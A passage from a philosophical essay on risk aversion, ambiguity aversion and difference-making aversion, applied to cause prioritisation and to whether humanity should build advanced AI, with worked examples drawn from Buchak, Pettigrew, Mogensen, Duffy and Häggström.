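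Greaves and colleagues suggest that people with this attitude may want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor whose work to prevent extinction turns out to change nothing may feel that her sacrifice was pointless. But if the meaning was supposed to come from benevolence, it is hard to see why a less benevolent choice would provide more of it. A better defence is that we usually know more about the effects of our own actions than about the total value of the world, so concentrating on those effects may be a useful rule of thumb. That is plausible for ordinary charity but much less so for the safety programme, where following the rule means rejecting an act that we already know makes the world safer.

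### What counts as doing nothing?

A person with this attitude also needs a default option to compare the others with. St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, objects that this favours the default for no good moral reason. For example, the default and an alternative might each carry a 50% chance of a tornado, but in different circumstances. A person averse to making a harmful difference would stick with the default, since the alternative might cause a tornado that would not otherwise have happened. Almost any large decision has side effects of this kind.

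For AI, the choice of default can determine whether a person who is cautious about the difference she makes favors building. On the gloomy view from the worked example, building advanced AI brings a 50% chance of flourishing and a 15% chance of dystopia. Suppose also that the outcome with AI is independent of the outcome without it. At k = 2, building scores −22 if not building is the default, and not building scores −62 if building is the default. Since the default always scores 0, she would stay with whichever option she regarded as the default. A person who is cautious about the world prefers not to build, by 5.0 to −1.7, whichever option is the default.

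St Jules proposes several remedies. One is to measure the difference in both directions and subtract, which here gives −22 − (−62) = 40 in favour of building. But at k = 2 the result is always twice the difference in expected utility, so this remedy removes the caution along with the bias. Another is to match outcomes by rank before comparing them, worst with worst and best with best. This prevents a person from choosing a stochastically dominated option, but in the gloomy example whichever option is the default is still preferred.

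### A 2023 comparison of causes

Difference-making aversion had a large effect in Laura Duffy's 2023 study for Rethink Priorities, *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which compared projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of existential catastrophe. To model caution about the world, Duffy applied REU to eight possible states, defined by whether farmed hens suffer greatly, whether farmed shrimp do, and whether a catastrophe destroys the value of the future. To model difference-making aversion, she applied the same kind of formula to the change each project makes. She also tried a rule that weights harms by their size instead of their rank.

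The table gives some of her results as powers of ten, so 3 means at least 1,000 units of benefit per $1,000 spent. A negative score means the project is worse than doing nothing. The units differ between columns, so only comparisons within a column are useful. For both existential-risk projects, the table shows the version whose effects last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

| Project | Expected value | REU | REU with strong ambiguity aversion | Difference-making REU |
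|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk, riskier project | 5 | 4 | −4 | −5 |
| Existential risk, safer project | 4 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Campaigns against cages for hens | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The riskier project had larger expected effects but was less likely to have any effect and more likely to backfire. Under difference-making REU, even slight risk aversion was enough to reject it. Someone who would need at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people to give up saving 10 for certain would fund none of the existential-risk projects. An expected-utility maximiser would need a 1% chance. With a power function, the 3% threshold corresponds to a k of only about 1.3.

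These results depend heavily on what counts as a difference. In the last column, a project gets credit only if it averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, so almost every outcome is a failure. Duffy also tried a model in which lowering the probability of catastrophe is valuable in itself. In that model, the safer project did well even under strong ambiguity aversion, while the riskier one was still worse than doing nothing. The results also depend on how long the effects are assumed to last. When they lasted only 100 to 1,000 years, the existential-risk projects were roughly comparable to the hen campaigns in expected value. Duffy acknowledged that many of the other inputs were guesses.

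She did not model futures worse than extinction, and mentioned suffering risks only as a possible extension. In her model, preventing a catastrophe preserves value that the future would otherwise lose. The good scores for existential-risk work under REU therefore depend on the assumption that survival is valuable, which Pettigrew's argument puts in doubt.

*Rethink's CURVE Sequence*, a review of the series to which the study belonged, similarly criticizes the series for treating existential risk as extinction alone, although advanced AI or artificial sentience might also lock in a better or worse future. Work on such lock-in could have more lasting effects than work against extinction, because a society that survives one danger can still die out later. The review adds that the series did not examine the problems with the alternative decision rules. That complaint is fair for difference-making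 aversion in particular, because this aversion strongly affected the results.

### Unknown odds

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for options whose probabilities are known over options whose probabilities are not. The standard example, from Daniel Ellsberg in 1961, has two urns. One contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other contains 100 balls in an unknown mixture of red and black. Offered $100 for drawing a chosen colour, many people prefer the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they are betting on. No single probability explains this, because they would have to think that red and black each had less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, when the two must add up to 100%.

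One rule that permits this preference is to calculate an option's value under each set of probabilities that the evidence leaves open, and use the lowest value. If the chance of drawing black from the unknown urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the bet is worth between $40 and $60. Under this rule it counts as $40, so the known bet, at $50, is better. A milder version uses a weighted average of the lowest and highest values.

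As with risk, a person can be averse to ambiguity in the world's prospects or in the difference she makes. Donors sometimes prefer malaria nets to work on extinction because trials have measured the effects of nets. Greaves and colleagues point out that this preference reflects aversion to ambiguity in the difference the donor makes, and that the risk of extinction is already extremely ambiguous without her donation. If that risk is somewhere between 1% and 30%, a measure that halves it narrows the range to between 0.5% and 15%. Judged by the least favourable probabilities, the measure reduces the risk by 15 percentage points, whereas halving a risk of exactly 10% would reduce it by only 5. Ambiguity about the size of a danger can therefore be a reason to reduce the danger, although ambiguity about whether the measure works is a reason to choose something else.

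### When the two attitudes conflict

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) compares three kinds of programme with the same expected value. A steady programme is nearly certain to make a small improvement. Existential insurance slightly lowers the chance of a terrible outcome, and an existential lottery ticket slightly raises the chance of a wonderful one.

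To put numbers on this, suppose the world has a 10% chance of ending up at −100, an 80% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 100. The insurance and the lottery ticket each change the relevant probability by one percentage point, while the steady programme adds 1.25 in the middle case. The last column supposes that the insurance and the ticket might have only half their expected effect, and uses that less favourable figure:

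| Programme | Gain at k = 1 | Gain at k = 2 | Gain at k = 2, least favourable odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Existential insurance | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Existential lottery ticket | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Caution about the world favours insurance, but ambiguity aversion favours the steady programme. For a person with both attitudes, the choice between those two depends on which attitude is stronger, and the lottery ticket comes last. As Buchak observes, an attitude to risk alone never makes the steady programme the best of the three. Difference-making aversion does make it the best. At k = 2, the difference made by the steady programme is worth 0.8 and the difference made by the insurance is worth 0.01.

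Work to prevent AI catastrophe is a form of insurance, and how well it works is often unknown. Building AI is partly like buying a lottery ticket, but it may also change the chance of the worst outcomes, and experts disagree widely about how much.

### What experts say about the odds

In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers concerned with AI safety and existential risk, all attending a summit on existential security, estimated the chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose power before 2100. Their median estimate was 25% and their mean was 34%. People who dismiss the danger would be unlikely to attend such a summit. In a survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more.

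In Noetel (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic results. They put 18 of the risks above 10%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. But the study's definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, any of which is much less severe than extinction.

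None of these figures is an estimate of the probability of a future worse than extinction, and very few such estimates exist. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* comes somewhat closer, with a question about large economies backsliding into authoritarianism, though such regimes need not be permanent or worse than extinction.

An ambiguity-averse person need not refuse to build AI, because the rule favours the option with the highest floor, even if its range is wider. Suppose she considers the hopeful, gloomy and protective views all plausible. The expected utility of building is then between 36 and 70, and that of not building is 16, so she would build, although she is much less sure what building is worth. If she also has k = 2, the floor for building is −1.7 and not building is worth 5.0, so she would refuse. Here, a moderate amount of risk aversion and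 the strictest form of ambiguity aversion together lead her to reject reasonable-looking odds, though neither does so alone.

The result also depends on whose estimates she counts as plausible. If she counts a 95% chance of extinction as plausible, with flourishing otherwise, the expected utility of building could be as low as 5, and she would refuse even at k = 1. Under the strict rule, she in effect follows the most pessimistic expert on her list. Under the milder version, with estimates of extinction from 0.01% to 95%, she would refuse only if she gave the worst estimate more than about 88% of the weight.

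### Which option has the less certain odds?

One view is that the odds are less well known if we build advanced AI. Nobody has built a system that exceeds people at most intellectual work, so we have no record of what follows, and estimates of the chance of extinction range from almost zero to near certainty. The risks without such systems are more familiar, because we have a long record of natural disasters and several decades of experience with nuclear weapons.

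One can also argue that not building advanced AI is the option with unknown odds. We have no experience of a world that tries to keep advanced AI from being built for centuries, so we don't know whether a ban would hold, how much power its enforcement would require or what other weapons people would invent in the meantime. We also can't infer much from history about the chance of a permanent tyranny, since the technology that might make one permanent is new.

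Over the next decade or two, the odds do seem less certain if we build. Over the long term, which is what matters for lasting dystopia, the second answer is at least as strong, and it makes a large difference. On the gloomy view at k = 2, building was the better choice if the chance of dystopia without AI was above 5.2%. An ambiguity-averse person has to compare that threshold with the highest chance she considers plausible. If she can't rule out a 6% chance, she should build, even if her best guess is 2%.

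This verdict is uncomfortable because she may be relying on assumptions that could each be plausible but can't both be true. She might assume that governments are too weak to control AI companies when she evaluates building, but strong enough to become permanent tyrannies when she evaluates a ban. It would be better to state which beliefs go together and compare the options under each combination, though she would still have to decide how to weigh the combinations.

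### A donor, a laboratory and a government

A donor who is averse to making no difference should prefer malaria nets or hen campaigns to most work on AI. She should be especially reluctant to fund work against s-risks, because both the danger and the effect of her money are so uncertain. A donor who is averse to ambiguity about the world might choose differently, because she has good reason to support measures that would help across a wide range of estimates, such as whistleblower protection, provided they are unlikely to backfire.

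A laboratory deciding whether to train a model may believe that the model is three times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one, perhaps because a less careful rival would otherwise take the lead. If the laboratory treats not training as the default, it is in the same position as the safety programme in the first example, and difference-making aversion counts against training. If it already plans to train, the same attitude counts against pausing, since a pause might allow a catastrophe that the model would have prevented. Ambiguity aversion gives the laboratory a reason to delay if further tests could rule out the worst estimates. If they can't, it has to compare the worst estimate for training with the worst estimate for letting its rivals go ahead without it.

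For a government, the default depends on the law. Difference-making aversion therefore counts against a prohibition where companies may train models without permission, and against granting a licence where they need one. The danger is the same under either law, so this is a poor basis for a decision that affects everyone. Under ambiguity aversion, the government should withhold permission if the least favourable plausible odds are worse with the model than without it. To apply this rule honestly, it must be as pessimistic about its own ability to enforce the law as it is about the model.

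## Whose attitude to risk should count

A government that permits or bans advanced AI decides for everyone, and so, in effect, does a company that builds it. In the worked examples so far, whoever made the choice used her own risk function. That is fine for Sheila's birdwatching trip. But if an official who is bolder or more timid than most people does the same with AI, she could subject billions of people to a gamble that most of them would refuse, or deny them one that most would take.

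### Caution as the default

Under Buchak's Risk Principle, when you choose for another person, you should use his attitude to risk if you know it. If you don't, you should assume he has the most cautious attitude within reason, which by her rough limit means a k of about 2.6. He then can't complain that you gambled with his interests, because either you were exactly as careful as he would have been or no reasonable person would have been more careful.

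Her analogy is a carpool. A driver who finds that the rear seatbelts are broken needs her passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if all of them would rather have left on time. Tastes have no such default, so someone buying ice cream for a friend may pick chocolate on very slim evidence that the friend prefers it. Buchak admits that decision theory gives no obvious reason to treat caution as a default, and defends the principle by how well it fits our ordinary practices and complaints.

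In her paper on climate change, she extends the principle to future people. We can't ask them how much risk they would accept, they haven't authorised us to decide for them, and we have no good reason to think their attitudes resemble ours. When the largest effects of a decision fall on a large group of future people, she concludes, the choice should therefore be very cautious. Her example compares unlimited emissions, which carry a 5% chance of drastic warming, with strict limits that cut the chance to 1%. Without drastic warming, everyone gets 500 units under the first policy and 0 under the second. Drastic warming means −1,000 for present people and −10,000 for future people under either policy. This gives the following values:

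| | Present people, k = 1 | Future people, k = 1 | Present people, k = 2.5 | Future people, k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited emissions | 425 | −25 | 319 | −764 |
| Strict limits | −10 | −100 | −25 | −248 |

If everyone is neutral about risk, both groups prefer unlimited emissions. If future people are cautious, with a k of 2.5, they are 516 units better off with strict limits. Present people lose less than that, whether they are equally cautious (344 units) or neutral (435 units). So strict limits are better overall if the two groups count equally.

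In the climate example, present people give up a little and future people face the disaster. With AI, people alive now might gain centuries of life or might all die. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy could be wonderful for present people and terrible for future ones. The carpool example also changes if a passenger is on the way to hospital, since the delay could then kill someone too.

### The roped hikers

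Pettigrew agrees that caution deserves special treatment, but thinks Buchak gives it too much. He imagines eight hikers roped together on a snowy mountain. The leader has to decide, with no time to consult the others, whether to climb a section where her fall would pull everyone down and injure them badly. All eight agree on the odds and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Five want to go on, but three are cautious enough to want to go down, and Pettigrew thinks the leader should go down.

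He concludes that cautious people should get extra weight but not a veto. As he reads Buchak's principle, we may not take a risk for an acquaintance if there is even a one-in-a-million chance that they would refuse it. Extended to groups, the principle would also forbid a government to build nuclear power stations if any reasonable citizen thought the dangers outweighed the benefits. He also limits the principle to choices that might harm someone. For example, we don't wrong a cautious friend by taking him to Bucharest, which might be merely good or absolutely wonderful, rather than Budapest, which is sure to be very good.

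Under Pettigrew's amended principle, we take a weighted average of everyone's risk functions, with larger weights for the more cautious, and use it to evaluate the total good each option might bring. He doesn't say how much larger the weights should be, but in the hiking example they determine whether the group should climb. Suppose the summit is worth 100, a safe descent 70 and injury 0, and the climb has an 80% chance of success. The climb is then worth 80 for the five bold hikers, with k = 1, and 64 for the three cautious ones, with k = 2. An equal average gives 74, which is more than 70, so the group should climb. The leader should turn back only if each cautious hiker counts for nearly three times as much as each bold one. If only one of the eight were cautious, he would have to count for about twelve times as much.

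### Is the real issue consent?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that most people would want the leader to turn back, but offer the simpler explanation that she shouldn't expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. They test this against two other cases. A surgeon may perform a risky operation that is beneficial on average if the patient has consented, even if she doesn't know how cautious he generally is. And it seems fine to give someone a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, though he might be very averse to risk. Pettigrew can allow the raffle ticket only because he restricts his principle to harms, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it more natural to appeal to the harm directly.

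Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also ask why one person's attitude to risk should bind anyone else. In Buchak's theory, an attitude to risk is a judgement about how to pursue one's goals. If it doesn't reflect what is good for the person who holds it, someone trying to promote that person's interests has little reason to follow it. They make an exception for legal proxies and elected representatives. This exception matters here because it covers many of the governments that would decide whether to permit advanced AI, though only in relation to their own citizens.

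The appeal to consent works well for the surgeon but less well for the hikers. If the leader knew that all her companions would want to go on, few people would blame her for climbing, even though none of them had been able to tell her so. Their attitudes would matter as evidence of what they would have agreed to. Buchak allows for something like this when she says that consent or hypothetical consent could replace knowledge in her principle.

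### When our choices decide who will be cautious

The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that many policies affect who will exist as well as how well people will live. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that such policies can affect how cautious the people who exist will be. In their example, you can have a child in your turbulent twenties or a different child in your stable thirties. The earlier child would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. The later child would be certain to have a satisfied life, and would grow up to love risk.

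Suppose the very happy life is worth 100, the satisfied one 50 and the very unhappy one 0. With r(x) = x², the earlier child values the gamble at 25 and would have preferred the certain 50. With r(x) = √x, the later child values the gamble at 71 and would have preferred it to the certain 50. If we go by the attitude of whichever child exists, whichever choice you make is wrong.

One solution is to judge each option only by the attitudes to risk of the people who would exist under it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with a second example. You will have a child whose life is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. You can live in a quiet suburb, where the child would grow up cautious, or in a city, where the child would grow up bold. Life in the suburb is slightly better, say by 5 units, whether the child is happy or unhappy. Judged by the cautious child's attitude, the suburb is worth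 30, and judged by the bold child's, the city is worth 71. Under this solution you should therefore choose the city, although the odds are the same and both outcomes are worse there.

Pettigrew foresaw part of this difficulty. He suggests that if we would refuse a gamble on behalf of each population that might exist, we should also refuse it when we don't know which one will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be cautious overall, and note that populations with different degrees of caution would raise the same puzzle. Buchak's default handles this better because it assigns the same attitude to everyone whose attitude we don't know.

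But the makers of advanced AI might know what attitudes to risk future minds will have. A company that designed digital minds could give them whatever attitude it liked, and a permanent regime might do the same to its subjects. If the principle required us to use the attitudes that people turn out to have, such a company could create minds that love risk and then expose them to it. Any acceptable version of the principle has to exclude attitudes that someone instilled to make a gamble look acceptable.

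### Adding up people or adding up outcomes

Mogensen raises the deeper problem that there are two ways to respect a group's risk attitudes. We can work out the total welfare in each outcome and then apply a cautious risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or we can work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own risk function, and then add up the results. With a fixed group of people and agreed probabilities, the two methods always give the same answer for expected utility, but they can give different answers for REU.

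Mogensen shows this by giving two people, Afryea and Beom-seok, different halves of the Allais problem. As before, there are 100 lottery tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars:

| Gamble | Person | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| E | Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F | Beom-seok | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok have the usual Allais preferences, so both prefer F, which gives Afryea the sure million and Beom-seok the 10% chance of five million.

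Yet whichever ticket comes up, the two gambles pay out the same prizes. On tickets 90 to 99, for example, both E and F give one person five million and the other one million, and they differ only in who gets which. Someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are, and not about who gets what, should therefore be indifferent between E and F. But if both people prefer F and we are still willing to choose E, it would be strange to say that we respect their attitudes. Mogensen concludes that respect for people's attitudes requires the second method, and that consequentialists, who judge acts only by the value of their outcomes, can't use it.

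This is awkward for Pettigrew, who aims his argument about extinction at consequentialists. He had already replied to a similar worry by pointing out that any plausible rule will sometimes override a unanimous preference. In his example, Ann is neutral about risk and Bob is slightly cautious, with a k of 1.4. One option gives Ann a coin flip between 12 and −8, and gives Bob nothing. The other gives Bob the coin flip and gives Ann 1 for certain. Both prefer the first option, because the flip is worth 2 to Ann and −0.4 to Bob. But the second option produces one more unit of total welfare however the coin lands, so anyone who wants to maximise the total must choose it.

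That is a good defence of maximising total welfare, but Mogensen claims only that we can't override a unanimous preference in the name of respecting people's attitudes. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew answered that we owe people a justification for our choice of risk function, not for the whole decision. Morality settles the utilities and evidence settles the probabilities, but many risk functions are reasonable, so we should choose one that reflects the attitudes of the people affected.

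Mogensen replies that if no risk function is a better means to good outcomes than the others, a consequentialist has no reason to favour the one that reflects people's attitudes, so the requirement must come from some other part of morality. He adds that if we chose E, we couldn't defend ourselves to Afryea and Beom-seok by pointing to the risk function they share, because E and F tie under every risk function. Mogensen seems right about this. Pettigrew can keep the requirement by adding a principle of respect to consequentialism. But a longtermist who doesn't accept that principle can then reject his stronger conclusion, that even people who are not cautious themselves should hasten extinction.

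### People who might never exist

Adding up each person's prospects creates another problem when different people exist in different outcomes. To calculate how good a gamble is for Afryea, we need to know how well off she is in every outcome. In an outcome where she never exists, she has no level of welfare, so we can't do the calculation. Mogensen considers three possible solutions.

One option is to treat non-existence as a welfare level of zero. Mogensen does not find this credible, since someone who doesn't exist has no welfare level, just as they have no height or weight. It would also have extreme results. Suppose a possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of existing with a life worth 100, and a one-in-a-billion chance of existing with a life worth −100. With k = 2, the chance of misery outweighs the chance of happiness by about 2,000 to 1, although happiness is a thousand times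 as likely. Since any particular person's chance of being born is tiny, this method would count against almost any policy that leads to future births.

A more promising idea is to consider each possible population separately, calculate every member's prospects on the assumption that this population exists, add them up, and then apply the risk function to the resulting totals. Mogensen credits Timothy Luke Williamson with a counterexample. There are three equally likely states, everyone has r(x) = x², and gambles G and H differ only in the last entry:

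| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | doesn't exist | 0 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | doesn't exist under G, 1 under H |

H differs from G only by adding a person with a life worth living, yet the method assigns G a value of 6.67 and H only 4.56. Under G, each state has a different population, so once we know who exists, we know the total. Under H, the same three people exist in states 2 and 3, so the method treats those states as one uncertain event and discounts each person's prospects for risk. It then applies the risk function again to the totals.

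The last option is to count only the attitudes of people who are certain to exist, and to leave everyone else to some more impersonal part of morality. Mogensen finds this reasonable, but says that it makes respect for people's attitudes largely irrelevant to the long-term future. Such respect would still be relevant to much of the decision about AI, because more than eight billion people already exist, and advanced AI could kill a large share of them or cure their diseases. But we could no longer use their attitudes to decide how cautious to be about the danger of a dystopia centuries from now.

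### What extra weight for caution would do

We can apply Pettigrew's averaging to the worked example about building AI. Suppose two-thirds of people are neutral about risk and one-third are as cautious as Buchak allows. On the gloomy view, the group should build if everyone counts equally, but should refuse if each cautious person counts slightly more than twice as much as each neutral one. On the hopeful and protective views, giving cautious people extra weight makes no difference, because even a group of only cautious people would build.

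This assumes that the whole group shares one set of probabilities and utilities, but real people don't. Of three equally cautious people, one might mostly fear that AI will kill everyone, another that a ban will lead to tyranny, and a third that she will die of cancer before AI finds a cure. Giving all three more weight doesn't settle whether to build advanced AI unless someone also decides which of their fears is the most realistic and how bad each outcome would be.

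Kowalczyk and Venkatesh mention a more even-handed approach, which ranks one option above another only if it is better under every reasonable attitude to risk. If the reasonable attitudes range from neutrality to Buchak's limit, this approach favours building on the hopeful and protective views and gives no answer on the gloomy one. This seems an honest description of the situation, but a government still has to do something when it has no answer.

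### The old, the sick and the young

People also have different interests in when AI arrives. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a later, safer launch. The threshold formula shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that successful AI would add 20 years to everyone's life and that failure would kill everyone at once. If we treat the remaining years as fixed and consider only a person's own lifespan, the highest acceptable risk is:

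| Years left without AI | k = 1 | k = 2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 46% |
| 20 | 50% | 23% |
| 40 | 33% | 14% |
| 60 | 25% | 10% |

An extremely cautious person with five years left to live would accept nearly twice as much risk as a risk-neutral person with sixty years left. Age can therefore matter more than attitude to risk, and a rule that averages people's attitudes but ignores whose life is at stake would miss this.

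Many moral views give extra weight to people who are badly off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, since the worst-off people tend to gain the most from it. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger. Giving extra weight to the badly off can therefore conflict with giving extra weight to the cautious, at least where the cautious mainly fear AI.

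The result would be different if years after about age 70 added little to a life. The young would then have the strongest claims, and a launch that might kill them would be much harder to justify. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old people seem to reject it. In a study that asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would trade for excellent health, over two-thirds would part with no more than a month. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that their claims are as strong as those of a child who might lose 70 years.

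Since people also care about their relatives and disagree about how dangerous AI is, we can't infer from someone's age how she would vote.

### Asking for consent

The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping the car over an opening drawbridge, with a 1% risk of killing everyone in it. Unlike the driver, who asks his passengers first, the companies have asked almost nobody.

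Häggström calls for collective consent through democratic elections in which the risk from AI is a central issue and voters understand it. He thinks neither condition holds at present. He doesn't think that every person should have a veto, as a patient has over surgery. A universal veto would prohibit nearly every large engineering project, and would have stopped most of the technological progress that has made people richer.

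In the 2026 essay *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent, and asks that a solid majority of the world's population agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Like Bostrom's other critics, Häggström objects that people care about more than their own well-being. He argues that it is paternalistic to override their other preferences because we think they really want a longer life.

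Consent avoids several problems with averaging. Nobody needs to estimate anyone's k, because people vote on the whole choice, with their own fears, values and beliefs about the odds. A vote would also respect a unanimous preference such as Afryea and Beom-seok's for gamble F. But voters can be wrong about the odds, and a majority can impose a risk on a minority just as a company can. Some sick people might also die because of a vote to wait. Häggström could reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Many people hold that view, but it is a separate moral claim from risk aversion or consent.

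Future people can't vote. If the main danger is extinction within a few years, this may not matter much, since nearly all the victims would be alive to vote. If the main danger is a dystopia that lasts for millions of years, a majority of today's population could accept the risk in exchange for longer lives and leave future people to suffer most of the harm. Buchak's default was meant for such cases, and the consent of people alive today doesn't replace it.

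### What the public would accept

Häggström says polls suggest that a silent majority, at least in the West, favours slowing the race towards superintelligence. He cites press reports of American opposition to smarter-than-human AI and British support for stricter rules. The polls are some evidence that the companies lack the consent he asks for, though they fall well short of a vote by the world's population.

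It is much weaker evidence of how much risk people would accept. Someone might oppose superintelligence because she is very cautious, because she thinks it will probably kill everyone, or because she expects little benefit from it. Häggström guesses that an average person, asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe would be worth taking for a life of 1,000 years, would react with disbelief rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He may be right, but he has no survey to support this, and people who refuse to name a figure may still accept some risk in practice.

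The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that a person would accept from AI her "Faust parameter". He puts his own at 2%, because he thinks AI might save humanity from other dangers. We can't tell how cautious someone is from even a precise figure like this. In the simple threshold model, where a world without AI is safe, a figure of 2% fits both a risk-neutral person who thinks success would be about 2% better than a future without AI and a person at Buchak's limit who thinks it would be about 5% better.

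Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, since the risks accumulate. If each release carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, 35 releases would more likely than not end in extinction. A useful survey would therefore ask about the total risk of a whole development programme. It would also tell people what they stood to gain and how likely a lasting tyranny was with and without AI, then vary these figures one at a time to see which ones changed people's answers.
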